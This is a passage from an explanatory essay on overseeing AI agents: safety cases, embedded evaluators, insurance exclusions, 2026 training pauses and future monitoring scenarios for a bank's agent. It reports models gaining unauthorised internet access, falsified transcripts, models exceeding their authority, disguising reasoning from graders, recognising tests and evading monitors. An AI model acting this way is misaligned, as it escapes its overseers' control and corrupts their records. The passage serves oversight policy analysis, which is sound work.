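A safety case combines such evidence in one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the practice comes from safety-critical industries.

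The bank's safety case might claim that its agent won't cause unacceptable harm when it checks new clients. To support this, the bank could show that the agent has no access to existing accounts, that an officer repeats the identity check before every refusal, that the monitor caught a stated share of planted mistakes, and that applicants can appeal. None of this requires reading the model's internal states. A safety case can therefore work around an observability gap if its claims about limits and human checks are true.

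To give the agent more authority, the bank would have to rely more on claims about the model's behaviour, which are much harder to support. It would also need the developer's help. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The proposal doesn't cover companies that build products on those models, so the bank might have to write its case without seeing the developer's.

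The people who write a safety case usually want to deploy the system, so they may overlook a danger or choose favourable evidence. A safety case can also look more rigorous than it is. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of complexity emerge as models become more capable.

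According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, which would largely have dealt with the falsified records in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise that reasoning. It says developers should limit how often a model recognises that it is in a test, and stop a run that exceeds the limit.

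IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run. Incidents would also count in the performance reviews of the managers responsible for the run. These are sensible incentives, but the reviewers it lists, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, all work for the company. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't set a standard for when a model is safe enough for a bank to use.

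### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator has less reason than a manager to approve a doubtful case. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment.

Amodei went further in a second essay on 30 November. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei wants a law guaranteeing such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed organisations would also have to test new models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.

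Embedded evaluators would avoid some of the limits that METR's investigators faced during their six days at OpenAI. They could choose what to examine and when, instead of waiting to be invited after an incident. Embedding them would also partly address Gardhouse and colleagues' objection that occasional inspections don't equip regulators to oversee agents or intervene in their actions.

But an evaluator with an employee's access faces the same uninformative reasoning and volume of traces as the employees. Evaluators who spend years inside a company may also come to share its assumptions. Their presence would help most with limits on access, and it would give the public more reason to believe a company's claims about its monitoring.

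### Insurance and its exclusions

An operator can insure against failures it can't see coming, but the premium will depend on how many the insurer expects. In the break-even example, suppose an insurer covers the part of each late loss above $100,000. If the operator catches 40% of failures early, the insurer should expect to pay $400,000 for each of six late failures, or $2.4 million a year. The premium would have to be higher than that, and would exceed what the agent earns. If the operator catches 90%, the insurer should expect to pay only $400,000 a year. Insurance can therefore protect a profitable deployment against a year with more late failures than expected, but it can't make an unprofitable one worthwhile.

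In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

Insurance exclusions can improve deployment decisions, because an operator that has to pay for its own failures has a strong reason to limit what its agents do. They can also mislead, because an insurer that cannot tell safe agents from dangerous ones may exclude both. An exclusion may therefore reflect the insurer's own observability gap rather than the agent's risk. And if an uninsured operator goes bankrupt, the people it harmed may get nothing.

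Insurers have a further reason for caution. They can spread independent losses over many customers, but if a thousand companies rent the same model, one faulty update could cause losses at all of them in the same week. Capping each agent's total losses would make this risk easier to insure.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Developers can also wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026, at different stages of development.

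| When | What the company did | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold | Two weeks for the pause | The Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities |
| September | OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had gained limited internet access on 20 September |
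| September | OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October | Still held back on 18 November | More time to meet its safety standards |
| November | Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January | At least six weeks | Precaution, not an incident |

Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authority. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models, and that Amodei promised to extend the training delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

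A delay is useful only if someone learns or builds something in the meantime. OpenAI used its August pause to strengthen its research systems and expand its monitoring. By November it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Before it adopts a significant new training method, it is also assessing how the method affects monitorability, which might prevent another unexpected drop like Astra's.

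These are real gains, but waiting puts a company with close rivals at a serious disadvantage. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause did real competitive harm. They add that they often make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

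OpenAI proposes that companies agree on a series of capability thresholds, and that no company pass one without showing that its safeguards are sufficient. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on the improvements in monitoring they would need before each threshold.

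Such an agreement would reduce the penalty for waiting only if companies could trust each other to keep it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Pachocki himself concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Amodei's plan relies on law instead, and includes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to help develop its successor.

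The bank's choice is easier than the developers' because it can use an existing model with narrow permissions while it waits for better monitoring. In the break-even example, refusing to deploy for a year would cost the operator $0.4 million to $1 million more than deploying a capped agent, even if the operator caught none of the agent's failures early. The bank should wait only if it can't enforce the cap, or if the possible harm is too serious for a cap to help.

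### Two paths to 2036

Agents will probably have much more authority in 2036 if operators can supervise how they use it. Suppose that by then the agent in the example does work worth $4 a task, but a late failure costs $2 million because the agent handles larger sums. The number of tasks, the number of failures and the cost of catching a failure early stay the same. The operator would then have to catch about 81% of failures early to break even, up from 62.5%. If agents' authority grows, monitoring has to improve just to keep deployment worthwhile.

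Early detection reaches 95% in the scenario where monitoring improves faster than agents' autonomy, and stays at 60% in the other. The capped agent in the table still does the old work, worth $2 a task, with losses of at most $100,000 from problems detected late.

| | Monitoring improves faster (95% caught early) | Monitoring falls behind (60% caught early) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with wide authority | +$2.81 million a year | −$4.12 million a year |
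| Agent with capped losses | +$1.76 million a year | +$1.48 million a year |

If monitoring falls behind, a careful operator still makes money, but it has to keep its agent on narrow work and earns about half of what it could with better monitoring. The bank might have a far more capable model in 2036 and still employ an officer to check every refusal. If monitoring improves faster, the bank could let the agent handle most refusals itself and use its officers for appeals.

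A good sign of the first path would be a series of new models that can work alone for longer than their predecessors and are also easier to monitor. Developers would have to evaluate each model with the same tests and at the same false-alarm rate, and include runs in which the model tries to evade the monitor. A sign against it would be detection rates that fall from one model to the next even as developers use more than today's 20% or so of computing power for monitoring.

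The evidence from 2026 leans towards the second path. OpenAI writes that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that monitorability and alignment will limit progress in the near term. But the best-measured decline is a single step, from Sol to Astra, which is too little to extrapolate over ten years. Monitors with access to Astra's actions also did much better than those that read only its reasoning.

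Operators may also give agents wide permissions before their monitoring justifies it, because rare failures take time to appear. A small company that runs the original agent on 20,000 tasks a year would have a serious failure about once in five years. With wide permissions and no early detection, it would earn $40,000 a year and lose an average of $100,000 a year to failures. But it would have a 37% chance of getting through its first five years without a failure, in which case it would record a steady profit.
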